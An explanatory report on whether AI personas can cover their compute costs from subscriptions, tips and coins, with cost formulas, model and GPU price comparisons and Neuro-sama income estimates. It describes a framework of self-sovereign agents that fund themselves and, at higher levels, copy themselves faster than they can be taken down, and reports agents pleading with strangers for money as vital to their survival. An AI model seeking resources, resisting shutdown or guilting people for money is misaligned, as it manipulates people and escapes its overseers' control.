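# Whether an AI persona can pay its own running costs from donations, tips and token income

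## What it means for an AI persona to pay its own way

An AI persona is a named character with a stable public identity whose words come from a language model. Some AI personas stream games and songs, some post on social media, and some write to people directly. Some receive money from their audiences, and the question is whether that money can pay for the computing that keeps the persona running. The known cases vary widely. In January 2026, the channel of Neuro-sama, an AI character on the streaming site Twitch, held over 160,000 active subscriptions, many of them gifts from other viewers, according to Tubefilter's *It's happening* (2026). In September of that year, AI agents were emailing strangers to ask for $20, as Tangermann (2026) reported in *AI Has Learned to Panhandle*.

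In this report, an agent is a program that lets a language model take actions, such as sending an email or making a payment, without a person approving each one. Some personas are agents, but a character that only answers chat messages doesn't need to be. Both kinds of persona normally have an operator, the person or organisation that runs the persona and holds its accounts.

Inference means running a trained model to produce output. Providers usually price it by the token, which is a word or part of a word, and charge for both the text the model reads and the text it writes. Crypto traders also use "token" for a tradable crypto asset, but "coin" is a better name for that to avoid confusion. A memecoin is a coin whose value rests on a joke or a trend.

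An operator can get a model in two main ways. One is to pay for a frontier API, which gives access over the internet to a leading model whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) stay with the provider. The other is to use an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download, and run it on a rented or purchased machine. API charges rise with every message, whereas a rented machine costs the same per hour however many messages it handles.

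### The break-even condition

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, put the requirement into a formula. Their subject is wider than personas: they define a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that acquires and allocates resources to sustain its own operation, with no ongoing human participation. The paper is an argument about where such systems might lead and what risks they carry, and it reports no experiment of its own. Its condition for an agent to fund itself is:

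E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

The left side is expected revenue over a chosen period, such as a day or a week, and the right side is the total operating cost over the same period, divided into five parts.

| Term | What it covers | What it might be for a persona |
|---|---|---|
| C_inf | Inference: model calls, tokens, or time on the chips that run the model | The API invoice, or rent on a machine running an open-weight model |
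| C_tool | External tools and language-model APIs | Speech synthesis, web search, image generation |
| C_cloud | Server rental and storage | The server that keeps the character online and stores its memory |
| C_tx | Fees on cryptocurrency transactions | Network charges for moving coins; zero for a persona that never handles any |
| C_retry | Waste from failures and repeated attempts | Tokens spent on replies that never reach the audience |

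The categories overlap a little. A call to a frontier API could count as C_inf or C_tool, but it should appear only once. A provider's invoice normally includes failed calls already, so someone should add C_retry only when estimating the bill from hours on air or posts per day.

A persona can meet this condition and still be unable to pay its bills, because the condition counts expected revenue. Suppose a persona costs $600 a month to run and its only income is a one-in-ten chance each month of receiving $10,000. Its expected revenue is $1,000 a month, so it passes. But it has a 90% chance of having no income to pay the first month's bill, and about a 53% chance (0.9⁶) of earning nothing for six months in a row. Qu and colleagues mention that an agent would keep reserves to absorb variance and failures, but the inequality doesn't include reserves.

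The inequality also has no term for the platform's share of a subscription, for tax, or for the operator's working hours. That omission is understandable for the agent Qu and colleagues have in mind, which receives payment straight into a crypto wallet it controls. For a streamer on a commercial platform, R has to be net income, meaning what remains for computing after platform shares, fees, tax and the operator's costs. Using gross receipts instead would make the test much too easy to pass.

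### Four levels of independence

The break-even condition belongs to a scheme of four levels. At Level 1, an agent can use tools and carry out long tasks, but a human sponsor supplies its accounts, computing and means of payment, and can end it by shutting down the process. Schneier's *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* reproduces an email whose sender fits this description. The sender described itself as an autonomous AI agent that had received a server, a crypto wallet holding $4.75, a metered model budget and 24 hours to bring the wallet up to $10. Even if it reached the target, the wallet balance alone would be little evidence of self-funding, since the sponsor had provided the model budget separately.

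An agent reaches Level 2 when it can hold and spend funds on its own and its expected revenue covers its costs. It still depends on a particular host, or on an account tied to somebody's identity, so whoever controls either can switch it off however much money it has. A Level 3 agent copies itself onto new machines faster than anyone can take the copies down. A Level 4 agent can also revise its own strategies, tools and code as conditions change.

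Whether an AI persona can pay its running costs is a Level 2 question. A more capable agent might use a surplus to rent more machines, but money alone does not give an agent the ability to copy or rewrite itself.

Level 2 also requires two separate things, enough money and control over it, and much of the confusion about self-funding personas comes from conflating them. A streamer's income may cover its running costs every month, but if its operator collects the subscriptions and pays the invoices, the streamer is still at Level 1 under a strict reading of the scheme.

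### Four things that "self-funding" can mean

A claim that a persona funds itself may amount to any of the following:

- its receipts exceed its computing bill;
- its receipts also cover the human labour that keeps it going;
- the persona itself decides how to spend the money;
- the balance lasts.

Each needs its own evidence, and a persona can cover its computing bill and still fail on everything else. In an invented example, a platform pays the operator of Pip, an AI chess commentator, $900 in March after taking its share, ignoring tax. Pip's computing bill is $600: $420 for inference, $70 for a synthetic voice, $60 for a server and storage, $15 in transaction fees and $35 for failed calls. Receipts exceed the bill by $300, so the operator can truthfully say that Pip paid for its own computing in March.

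The operator also spent 40 hours that month fixing faults, moderating the chat and setting up games. At $25 an hour that comes to $1,000, which brings the full cost to $1,600 and turns the surplus into a shortfall of $700. Operators often leave out their own labor because nobody bills them for it, but it can be large even for a very popular persona. Vedal, the developer behind Neuro-sama, said in a 2023 interview that the character was his full-time job, according to The Daily Dot's *An AI-powered VTuber has become the top Twitch streamer*. A hobbyist who enjoys the work may reasonably ignore unpaid hours when asking only whether the hobby costs any cash, but those hours matter when somebody claims that the persona could carry on without its operator.

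Pip fails most plainly on control of the money. The operator holds the bank account, picked the model and pays the invoices by card. Pip's stream has a running joke about saving up for a better voice, but the operator wrote the joke into Pip's instructions, and no purchase depends on it. Evidence of real control would include payments that followed from the model's output with no person approving them, and a wallet that no one else could empty. Qu and colleagues note, in discussing agents that copy themselves, that a developer who shares a wallet with the agents can hinder their operation by withdrawing the funds. A wallet address in a persona's profile is therefore little evidence of control unless it is clear who holds the keys.

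One viewer gave $500 of Pip's $900 March revenue in a single evening, to mark the channel's anniversary. In April and May, Pip receives $400 a month, while its costs stay at $600. The $300 left over from March shrinks by $200 a month, so Pip's runway, the time its reserve lasts at the current gap between costs and income, is six weeks. Pip's revenue covers its costs in March ($900 against $600) but not over the three months from March to May ($1,700 against $1,800). Whether Pip pays its own way therefore depends on the period, which the inequality doesn't specify.

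Large audiences do not remove this problem. Horetski (2026) reported in *Jynxzi dethrones Vedal987’s AI VTuber Neuro-sama as most-subscribed Twitch streamer* that three weeks after its record, Neuro-sama's channel had dropped to second most-subscribed on Twitch, behind one with 81,676 subscribers. Streams Charts (2026), an audience tracker, listed 32,343 paid subscriptions for Neuro-sama's channel on 6 February. The tracker seems to count more narrowly than the sources of the January figure, so the gap between the two numbers overstates the fall by an unknown amount, but a record month is still a poor guide to a year.

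Qu and colleagues argue that self-sufficiency need not be continuous, and that an agent could count as self-funding if it is profitable in a narrow field or during intermittent periods of operation. This is reasonable, since many seasonal businesses work that way. But an agent that stops when its balance reaches zero can never run a deficit, however little it earns. An operator can also break even by switching to a cheaper model or by cutting a daily stream to one evening a week. A claim to break even therefore means little unless it states the model, the amount of activity and the period.

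### Attention, work and investment

The reason people give money to a persona affects how long the income will last. Attention-derived revenue is money paid because people watch, like or bet on the persona. It includes subscriptions, tips and gifts, as well as sponsors' fees, since sponsors are buying access to the audience. Pay for work is money for a result that the customer would want from anyone able to deliver it, such as a piece of code or a translation.

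Qu and colleagues build their case largely on work and trading. They define economic self-sustainment as earning revenue from activities with measurable market value, and their examples include freelance projects and financial markets. They acknowledge that their evidence for work is thin. They cite the Remote Labor Index, a 2025 benchmark of realistic freelance jobs, on which a leading agent of the time completed about 2.5% of projects to an acceptable standard. Models have improved a good deal since then, so the figure is probably out of date. They also cite an agent that, according to its builder, published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. That income came through a platform's monetization scheme, so it looks more like payment for attention than a fee for work, and the $200 is revenue with no costs subtracted. Qu and colleagues say that one of the main gaps in the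 field is the lack of tests that measure revenue and cost together.

The paper finds that most existing agents with their own crypto wallets depend on a single source of money, typically issuing a memecoin, which makes them fragile. So the agents closest to Level 2 have mostly been funded by the attention they attract, although in theory a Level 2 agent supports itself by working.

Some requests mix gifts and sales. *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (Koebler, 2026) quotes Jeff Sebo, a New York University academic who studies AI consciousness. He received about 40 emails in a week from agents on iLands, a platform where agents can use their earnings to buy computing. Most asked for money, either as a donation or as payment for a service. *AI bots are flooding researchers with requests for data, money and collaboration* (Mint, 2026) reports that an agent offered another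 researcher an AI-generated portrait for US$20 and pleaded that the payment was vital to its survival. A buyer who pays because of the plea is making a gift, even if the email calls it a sale. One test is whether the buyer would have paid the same price to an ordinary supplier who made no appeal.

Investment is money that somebody puts in for a share of later profits, or to keep the persona running until it earns. It can pay bills and keep the persona running longer, but it counts as part of the reserve, not as revenue. The same applies to an operator's own top-ups. On iLands, users were still buying about 80% of the tokens their agents consumed, according to a founder's estimate that Inc. Russia reported, citing the journal *Nature*. Memecoin purchases are harder to classify because the buyers hope for a profit. But they ordinarily acquire no claim on the persona's earnings, and the coin's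 price depends on whether other people stay interested, so the resulting income counts as attention-derived.

Writing a post takes the same number of tokens whether ten people read it or a million do, although answering those readers costs more as their number grows. With paid work, each job adds its own computing cost. For a persona that earns its income from attention, it therefore makes sense to look for an audience size at which income covers costs.

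### The order of the estimate

The analysis starts with costs, because many model and hosting prices are public and an outsider can work out a monthly bill without seeing the operator's accounts. Each kind of income is then estimated separately, because a subscription renews or lapses, a tip may never recur, and a holding of coins may sell for far less than its quoted price suggests. Subtracting deductions from these receipts gives the amount the operator can spend on computing. Comparing that net income with the monthly bill gives the balance and the audience size needed to break even. Any surplus is then compared with the price of training a model or obtaining a model's weights, since these purchases differ in size from a monthly inference bill.

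## Work out the monthly cost of running the persona

The monthly inference bill depends on how often the persona replies, how many tokens go into each reply and how many come out:

monthly cost = 30 × replies per day × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)

The examples here start from Claude Opus 5.5, a leading closed model. In September 2026 its list price was $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, and Anthropic's public price list, *Pricing*, still showed the same figures in mid-November. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released that month, costs twice as much for both input and output.

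The same conversation can cost different amounts on two models with the same price per token, because models divide text into tokens differently. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, puts a token of ordinary English at three to four characters. For recent Claude models, a million tokens is about 555,000 words, according to *Claude API Pricing 2026* (2026), a guide by the software firm MetaCTO. For earlier Claude models it was about 750,000 words, so the same text now takes about 35% more tokens.

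Three invented personas cover most of the range:

- The posting account writes 50 posts and replies a day on a social network. Before each one it reads 10,000 tokens, which include its character instructions, samples of its style and the thread it is answering.
- The daily streamer is on air for eight hours a day and responds to chat or to a game every 15 seconds. Each response is short, and some of its 100 tokens are commands that move the avatar.
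- The always-on agent takes a step every 30 seconds, day and night. A step might be checking messages, looking something up or writing a post, and each one involves reading 50,000 tokens of instructions, notes and recent history.

| Persona | Replies or steps a day | Tokens in | Tokens out | Cost of each | Cost per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posting account | 50 | 10,000 | 500 | $0.05 | $75 |
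| Daily streamer | 1,920 | 8,000 | 100 | $0.034 | $1,960 |
| Always-on agent | 2,880 | 50,000 | 500 | $0.21 | $18,100 |

The posting account costs about as much a month as a hobby, and the always-on agent costs more than many people earn. All three use the same model at the same price, so the difference comes mostly from how active each one is and how long its prompts are.

### Why reading costs more than writing

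Output accounts for $15 of the posting account's $75 monthly cost, but only $115 of the streamer's $1,960 and $864 of the agent's $18,100. A common mistake is to count only the words the audience sees, which would leave out 94% of the streamer's cost.

Input is so large because a language model keeps no memory between calls. For the persona to stay in character and follow a conversation, the operator's software has to resend the instructions and the earlier conversation with every new message. In a conversation of n exchanges, each adding t tokens, the model processes t × n(n + 1)/2 tokens in total. With 100 exchanges of 150 tokens each, the conversation ends at 15,000 tokens, but the model has processed 757,500. Doubling the number of exchanges almost quadruples that total. Operators usually limit the growth by dropping or summarizing old messages, so the three examples assume a fixed prompt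 size.

Prompt caching lowers the cost of this repeated reading. The provider stores the results of processing a prompt, and if the next prompt begins with exactly the same text, it reuses them and charges less for that part. Reading from the cache costs a tenth of the ordinary input price on most Claude models, but a twentieth on Opus 5.5 ($0.20 per million tokens). Storing new text costs more than ordinary input. On Opus 5.5, the price is $5 per million tokens if the text stays in the cache for five minutes, or $8 for an hour.

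Suppose 90% of the always-on agent's input comes from the cache. Each step then involves:

- 45,000 tokens read from the cache, at $0.20 per million: $0.009
- 5,000 new tokens, stored for the next step, at $5 per million: $0.025
- 500 tokens of output, at $20 per million: $0.010

A step costs 4.4 cents instead of 21, so the monthly bill falls from $18,100 to about $3,800. Leaving out the extra storage charge would give about $3,370. Leaving it out and using the more common one-tenth rate would give about $4,150. With the same 90% assumption, the streamer's bill falls from $1,960 to about $430.

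These savings depend on how much of the input comes from the cache. The input must match the stored text from the beginning, so a streamer that drops its oldest chat message before every reply pays full price again for nearly everything after the character instructions. Dropping old messages in large blocks, every hundred replies or so, avoids most of this expense. If only half of the always-on agent's input came from the cache, its bill would be about $12,100. If none did, but the operator kept paying to store the input, the bill would be about $22,500, more than with no caching at all.

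The streamer and the agent make calls seconds apart, so a five-minute cache lasts long enough. The posting account makes a call about every half hour if it posts around the clock, so the cache would expire between calls. If its posts aren't urgent, batch processing is a better option. Anthropic takes 50% off requests that it can process in batches at its own pace, which would cut the account's cost from $75 to $37.50.

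Once caching has made input cheap, output makes up more of the bill. Many models produce hidden reasoning before they answer, and providers charge for it as output, according to the table of rates in eesel's *Claude Opus 5 pricing in 2026* (2026). If the streamer's model spent 400 tokens thinking before each 100-token reply, that would add about $460 a month, which would roughly double the bill with caching but raise it by less than a quarter without it. A streamer answering a live chat may also want Anthropic's fast mode, which produces output up to 2.5 times as quickly but doubles the price of every token on Opus 5.5.

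### The same personas on cheaper models

Few personas need a model like Opus 5.5 for every reply. Claude Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic sells for simple, high-volume work, costs $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, one-fortieth of the price of Opus 5.5. Haiku costs five times as much for prompts over 100,000 tokens, but all three examples are well below that limit.

Kimi K3.1 Pro was one of the strongest open-weight models in late 2026. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) gives its API price as $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, half that of Opus 5.5. It also reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored the model at 55 on its index of model ability, against 58 for Opus 5.5. Moonshot AI released the weights in early November, according to *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (TechNode, 2026), so operators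 can either pay for API access or run the model themselves.

| Persona | Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posting account | $75 | $37.50 | $1.90 |
| Daily streamer, no caching | $1,960 | $979 | $49 |
| Daily streamer, 90% cached | $430 | $256 | $13 |
| Always-on agent, no caching | $18,100 | $9,070 | $454 |
| Always-on agent, 90% cached | $3,800 | $2,290 | $114 |

The cached figures for Kimi assume that reading from the cache costs a tenth of the input price, as it did on the previous version, and that storage carries the same 25% surcharge as Anthropic's. With caching, Kimi costs about 60% as much as Opus 5.5 instead of half, because Anthropic's discount on cached text is larger.

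Switching from Opus 5.5 to Haiku 5.5 saves more than any other change in the table, but it is also the change most likely to affect what the audience gets. Indexes of coding and reasoning don't measure whether a character is funny, so they can't show whether a streamer would lose viewers by using a small model. A persona may well run for $13 a month, but that figure is little help in estimating what the same persona would cost on a leading model.

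Kimi's discount is modest for an open-weight model. On OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, closed models cost a median of 5.6 times as much as open-weight ones in November 2026, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Open models cost a fifth of closed ones* (2026), an automated analysis of 358 list prices. The margin of error is wide (3.75 to 9.05 times), and the analysis compares whole groups of models rather than pairs of similar ability. Still, it suggests that operators who can accept a smaller open-weight model have many cheap ones to choose from.

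An estimate also needs next month's price. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists Gemini 4 Carbon, a Google model, at $2 and $10 per million tokens until 30 November, and at $4 and $20 after that. The streamer's uncached bill on that model would be $979 in November and $1,960 in December for the same usage.

### Renting a machine instead

To run an open-weight model, a rented machine needs enough memory on its graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do the calculations, to hold all the weights:

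memory needed = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

A model's parameters are the numbers in its weights. Each takes two bytes of memory at 16-bit precision, one at 8-bit and half a byte at 4-bit. A model with 70 billion parameters therefore needs 140 GB at 16-bit precision but only 35 GB at 4-bit, which usually lowers quality somewhat. The machine also needs memory for the conversations in progress.

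Kimi K3.1 Pro is far larger. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes it as a version of Kimi K3 with further training, so K3's published design is a reasonable guide to its size. *Kimi K3*, a technical profile by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, mostly stored at 4-bit precision. They take up at least 1,400 GB of memory (2.8 trillion × 0.5 bytes), and somewhat more in practice because parts of the model keep a higher precision. The model uses only 104 billion parameters for any one token, which reduces the calculation but not the memory, since the next token may need different ones.

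The rent for a full month is:

monthly rent = number of GPUs × hourly price × 730

On 28 November 2026, EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) listed Nvidia's H100, a chip with 80 GB of memory, at $2.95 an hour and the newer B300, with 288 GB, at $10.85. Servers usually have eight GPUs, and an average month has 730 hours. One B300 server would have more than enough memory for Kimi's weights and would cost about $63,400 a month. Three H100 servers could also hold the weights and would together cost about $51,700 a month, but they would be slower.

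Even these figures are minimums. SemiAnalysis reports that Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 chips for K3, and 64 would cost about $507,000 a month with B300s or $138,000 with H100s. Buying the always-on agent's inference on the same model through an API would cost about $2,290 a month. An operator would need to run about 28 such agents for a single B300 server to match the API's price, and about 220 for 64 B300s, assuming the machines could handle them all.

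Rental quotes are hard to compare. In October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) found a median advertised price of $3.53 an hour for an H100, 29% above the transaction index. A long lease doesn't always lower the price much. Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 five-year closed-end price rises to 84,000, index still consolidates* reported a five-year quote in east China that was only about 3% below a one-year quote elsewhere in the country. Quotes can also go out of date quickly. H200 rents had risen 160% since January, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. S&P Global Energy, which launched daily price assessments for four Nvidia chips in late 2026, publishes separate figures for on-demand machines and for interruptible ones, which the provider can take back. An interruptible machine may suit a persona that only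 posts, but one that streams could be cut off during a broadcast.

Most hobbyists would rent a single GPU and run a much smaller model. On 14 November, overfeed.news' *GPU rental prices*, a tracker of two rental marketplaces, showed a typical price of $1.456 an hour for one version of the RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card with 96 GB of memory. Renting it all month would cost about $1,060. The 70-billion-parameter model would fit on the card at 8-bit precision, with 26 GB left over.

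This is very poor value for the posting account. If each post takes 20 seconds to produce, the card is in use for only 17 minutes a day, and the operator pays $1,060 for work that would cost $75 on Opus 5.5 or $1.90 on Haiku 5.5. API providers can charge so little for occasional use because they run other customers' requests on the same hardware in between.

The always-on agent looks busier, but it would also leave most of a machine unused. It writes 500 tokens every 30 seconds, or about 17 a second. If a rented H100 can write 1,000 tokens a second when it handles many conversations at once, the rent at full use comes to $0.82 per million output tokens. That is far less than the $20 for Opus 5.5 or the $10 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, though still more than the $0.50 for Haiku 5.5. With only this agent on the machine, the rent comes to about $49 per million. Reading the agent's long prompts would use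 some of the remaining capacity, but the persona would still be paying for the rest to sit idle. Dividing the rent by the GPU's maximum speed therefore greatly understates what this agent would cost per token.

Whether renting a card is cheaper than using an API depends on which API model the one on the rented card can replace. The streamer's operator could rent the 96 GB card only while the show is on, for 240 hours a month, and pay about $350. That is less than the $430 that Opus 5.5 costs with caching, but Haiku 5.5 would cost only $13. The always-on agent could use the same card all month for $1,060, compared with $3,800 for Opus 5.5 and $114 for Haiku 5.5. An operator can also lower the cost by sharing one machine among several personas, or by using a gaming computer they already own and paying only for electricity.

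Some operators have reasons other than cost to rent a machine. A company that sells API access can withdraw a model or close an account, but an operator with a copy of the weights can move them to another machine.

### Voices, pictures, searches and servers

The model is often only part of a persona's computing bill, and a cheap model may be the smallest part. Prices for synthetic speech and pictures vary widely with quality. If the streamer speaks for half its time on air, it produces 7,200 minutes of speech a month, and each cent per minute adds $72. Even at one cent a minute, the voice would cost more than Haiku 5.5 does without caching. If the posting account adds a picture to every post, it needs 1,500 pictures a month, and each cent per picture adds $15. At five cents each, the pictures would double the account's bill on Opus 5.5.

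An avatar needs a computer to draw it and send out the video. Many streamers use their own, but an operator can also rent one. Overfeed.news showed a typical rental price of $0.408 an hour for the RTX A4500, a modest workstation card, or about $98 for 240 hours. That price had more than doubled in a week, so it is an unreliable basis for a budget.

Anthropic charges $10 per 1,000 web searches. One search per post adds $15 a month to the posting account, and one every ten steps adds $86 to the always-on agent. Anthropic also charges for the search results as input tokens. Tools add to the input even when the model doesn't use them, because their descriptions go into every prompt. Anthropic's tools for operating a computer take up about 4,500 tokens, so giving them to the streamer would increase its input by more than half. That adds $1,040 a month on Opus 5.5 without caching, or about $52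 if the descriptions always come from the cache. Screenshots cost extra because Anthropic charges for them as image input.

The program that runs the persona is comparatively cheap to host. Anthropic's managed service for agents charges $0.08 an hour while the agent is working, or at most $58 for a 30-day month. Hosting a posting account that works for minutes a day would cost cents a month.

Credits can hide some of these costs. Anthropic's *Plans & pricing* lists a $100 monthly subscription, meant for people who use Claude themselves, that includes $100 of API credits. An operator who already has that plan could run the posting account at no extra cost, but would still be paying for the computing through the subscription.

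### Cost figures from sellers

Companies that host agents also publish cost figures, but they have an interest in making agents look affordable. One is build or die, a platform where agents pay for their inference from a deposit. Its *AI Agents as On-Chain Micro-Startups* (2026) puts a lightly active agent on a Claude Haiku model at $3 to $15 a month, and a heavily active one on a leading model at $200 to $2,000.

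The platform also publishes spending data, which support only the lower range. Its eight highest-spending public agents had spent $51.73 between them over 3,268 cycles of activity. All eight were 37 days old, so they averaged about $5 each per 30 days. None came close to the $200 the platform gives as the low end for a heavy agent.

These agents were cheap largely because they did so little. The busiest ran about 16 times a day, while the always-on agent takes 2,880 steps a day. At the platform's average of 1.6 cents a cycle, 2,880 cycles a day would cost about $1,370 a month. A low monthly cost is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many calls the agent makes.

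A genuine example can mislead in the same way. Anthropic's price list includes a one-hour coding session on Opus 5.5 that reads 50,000 tokens, writes 15,000 and costs $0.58, including hosting. Multiplying that by 720 hours gives $418 a month. The always-on agent would cost over 40 times as much without caching, and about nine times as much with it, because it reads 50,000 tokens at each step and takes 120 steps an hour.

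Savings also depend on the pattern of use. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Puts Typical Token-Billed Claude Opus 5.5 Savings at 40%* (2026) reported that Anthropic estimated typical customers would pay 40% less for Opus 5.5 than for its predecessor, although the price per token fell by only 20%. Part of the difference comes from the list price of reading from the cache, which fell by 60%. The always-on agent, with 90% of its input cached, would save about 34%, while the posting account, which doesn't use the cache, would save 20%.

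### Broadcasting and private chat

The streamer's inference bill would be the same with ten viewers or ten thousand. The persona can respond only once every 15 seconds, so with a larger audience, more people watch each reply and more of the chat goes unanswered. With caching, the bill is $430 a month, which is $43 per viewer with ten viewers and about 4 cents per viewer with ten thousand. Much the same is true of a posting account if the operator limits how many comments it answers. Without a limit, every additional reply costs 5 cents on Opus 5.5.

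In private chat, each fan gets separate replies, so the cost rises with the number of fans. Suppose each fan sends 20 messages a day, and each reply uses as many tokens as one of the streamer's. On Opus 5.5 without caching, a fan costs $20.40 a month. A five-minute cache reduces this to about $5.50 if the fan sends all 20 messages in one sitting, with no gap longer than five minutes, because the first message each day stores the prompt and the other 19 reuse it. A fan who spreads the messages through the day, more than five minutes apart, doesn't benefit from the cache and costs nearly four times as much.

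For a persona that does both, the bill has a fixed part and a part that grows:

monthly cost = fixed cost + cost per fan × number of fans in private chat

Private chat with 78 fans costs $430 a month, as much as the streamer's entire inference bill. With 1,000 fans, it costs $5,500. These figures assume average use, but a few fans may talk far more than the rest. A fan who sends 200 messages a day in one sitting costs about $46 a month, even with caching.

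Private chat also gives a rented machine its best chance of paying off, because many fans writing at different times keep it busy. At $1,060 a month, the 96 GB card would cost the same as Opus 5.5 with caching at about 190 fans, if the card's smaller model is good enough for them. Haiku 5.5 costs only about 16 cents per fan a month, so the card would need about 6,700 fans to match it. That many fans would send an average of 1.6 messages a second, and more in the evenings, which may be too much for one card.

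An operator can use different models for different tasks. With Opus 5.5 on stream and Haiku 5.5 in private chat, 1,000 fans would add about $160 a month to the bill instead of $5,500.

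## Estimate income from subscriptions, tips and gifts

Operators rarely publish their accounts, but anyone can usually see how many people follow a persona. The ordinary estimate of income starts from that number:

monthly income = followers × paying share × monthly payment + tips + sponsorship

The paying share is the fraction of followers who have a paid subscription that month. The monthly payment is the part of each subscription that the platform passes on to the operator. On Twitch, the cheapest subscription costs $4.99 a month and the standard split is half and half, according to GrowthScribe's *Who Has the Most Subs on Twitch Right Now?* (2026), a guide on a marketing blog. The operator therefore receives about $2.50 per subscription, or about $250 a month if 1% of a persona's 10,000 followers subscribe.

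An estimate should list tips and sponsors' fees separately because they can't be calculated from the number of subscribers. It should include sponsorship only when there is evidence of a deal, since sponsorship depends on individual contracts.

### The strongest case

Neuro-sama, which appears on its developer Vedal's Twitch channel, has far more followers than any other AI streamer of its kind. Its best-known figures come from a subathon, a marathon broadcast in which each gifted subscription extends a countdown clock. The subathon began on 19 December 2025, and by 2 January 2026 the channel had over 162,000 active subscriptions (Adler, 2026, *AI-Generated Streamer Neuro-sama Becomes Twitch's Most-Subscribed Channel*). The Daily Dot gave the total as 296,482 on 6 January. GameSpot's *This AI VTuber Just Beat A Huge Twitch Record* reported that it had passed 328,900 with about 22 hours left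 on the clock.

Much of the increase came from Hype Trains. A Hype Train starts when viewers suddenly buy a lot of subscriptions or Bits, the virtual currency they send with chat messages. They then have five minutes to reach the next level. The clock resets at each level, but each level takes more money than the last. Iyer (2025) reported in *Vedal's AI VTuber Neuro-sama shatters Twitch Hype Train record again* that the channel reached level 123 on 23 December, with 118,989 subscriptions and 1,000,073 Bits. In early January it reached level 126, a Twitch record, with 126,273 subscriptions and 1,194,921 Bits.

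The January train probably came after the total had reached 162,000, although some reports credit the train with producing that total. Adding the train's 126,273 subscriptions to the 2 January count gives about 289,000, close to the 296,000 reported four days later.

Viewers paid $630,102 for the 126,273 subscriptions if all were of the cheapest kind, according to *Vedal987 smashes Twitch Hype Train record for third time*. A half share of that would be about $315,000. Streamers receive $1 for every 100 Bits, so the Bits added only about $12,000. Tubefilter estimated that a similar train in January 2025, with 84,904 subscriptions and 1,201,225 Bits, earned the channel over $200,000. The train a year later had about 50% more subscriptions and nearly the same number of Bits.

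The most commonly quoted estimate of Neuro-sama's income is at least $400,000 a month. It comes from the gaming site Dexerto, whose *An AI-powered VTuber is now the most popular Twitch streamer* valued each subscription at $5 and applied Twitch's standard split. Wilkins, in *Gone Tubin'*, repeated the estimate when the subscription count was 165,268, which at $2.50 each after the split comes to about $413,000. A few days later, ITC.ua's *Сгенерированный ИИ аниме-бот стал самым популярным Twitch-стримером в мире* (2026) multiplied the newer count of 296,482 by the full $5 to get about $1.5 million a month. That is what viewers would have paid, before Twitch took its share.

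These figures are estimates, not audited income. Each is a tracker's count multiplied by a standard price, although Twitch charges less in some countries and Vedal's contract is private. The $2.50 per subscription may well be too high. GrowthScribe lists third-party income estimates for five of the largest channels, and dividing these by the channels' active subscriptions gives $0.68 to $2.16 per subscription. At those rates, 165,268 subscriptions would bring in about $113,000 to $357,000. This range is rough because the income estimates and subscription counts may come from trackers with different methods. However, the $400,000 excludes advertising, Bits, donations, sponsorship and anything the character earns on Bilibili, a Chinese video site where it also streams.

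### A peak is not a monthly income

Viewers had bought about 158,000 of the 162,000 subscriptions, or 97%, as gifts for other people, according to Spilled's *Vedal987 hits 162,000 active Twitch subscriptions and becomes the platform’s most-subscribed channel*. One viewer can buy hundreds of gifts in an evening, so subscribers far outnumbered the people who paid. A gift also expires at the end of its term, and the recipient has never agreed to pay anything.

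The subathon gave fans a reason to buy subscriptions all at once, because their money kept the broadcast going. At one point the channel gained about 100,000 subscriptions in roughly two hours. GameSpot reported that Vedal eventually asked viewers to stop and told them they had already given more than was needed. Evil Neuro, a second AI character on the channel, pleaded with them to extend the clock a little.

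The count fell quickly after the event. Horetski put it at 75,491 on 26 January. By May the channel was not in GrowthScribe's top ten, so it presumably had fewer than the tenth-placed channel's 24,759.

| Date | Active subscriptions | Value at $2.50 each |
|---|---|---|
| Before the surge, December 2025 | about 7,500 | $18,800 |
| 2 January 2026 | about 162,000 | $406,000 |
| 6 January | 296,482 | $741,000 |
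| Near the end of the subathon | over 328,900 | $822,000 |
| 26 January | 75,491 | $189,000 |
| May | probably under 24,759 | under $62,000 |

The lower Streams Charts count for 6 February isn't comparable with this series. The tracker usually misses subscriptions bought while a channel is offline, and it counts an automatic renewal only if the viewer announces it in chat (Murko, 2026, *Twitch subs leaderboard*).

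A yearly average is more useful than any single row. If the subathon's peak of 328,900 subscriptions each paid $2.50 once, and the channel had 7,500 subscriptions in each of the other eleven months, the average would be about $86,000 a month. With 25,000 in each of the other months, it would be about $126,000. Both averages are far below $400,000, even though they include a peak twice as high as the one behind the press estimate. Such peaks do seem to recur, as Streams Charts recorded 167,017 subscriptions for the channel in January 2025, during an earlier surge. But an operator who relies on them is counting on one successful event a year.

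Neuro-sama can probably cover its computing bill without the event. Spilled reports that Vedal has said in various streams that development and running costs are between $1,000 and $7,000 a month. At $2.50 each, 7,500 subscriptions bring in $18,750, well above the top of that range before tax and the operator's labor. At GrowthScribe's lowest implied rate, they would bring in about $5,100, so the channel would need tips or advertising to cover costs of $7,000.

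Other channels show the same pattern. Kai Cenat, a human streamer, reached a record 1.1 million subscriptions during a marathon in September 2025. He then largely stopped streaming, and by May 2026 he had about 19,900. Another streamer, Pestily, became the most-subscribed on Twitch with 132,310 subscriptions, according to Insider Gaming. The cause was a promotion that rewarded *Escape from Tarkov* players for gifting subscriptions, and many of those buyers may have wanted the rewards more than the channel.

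### How many people pay

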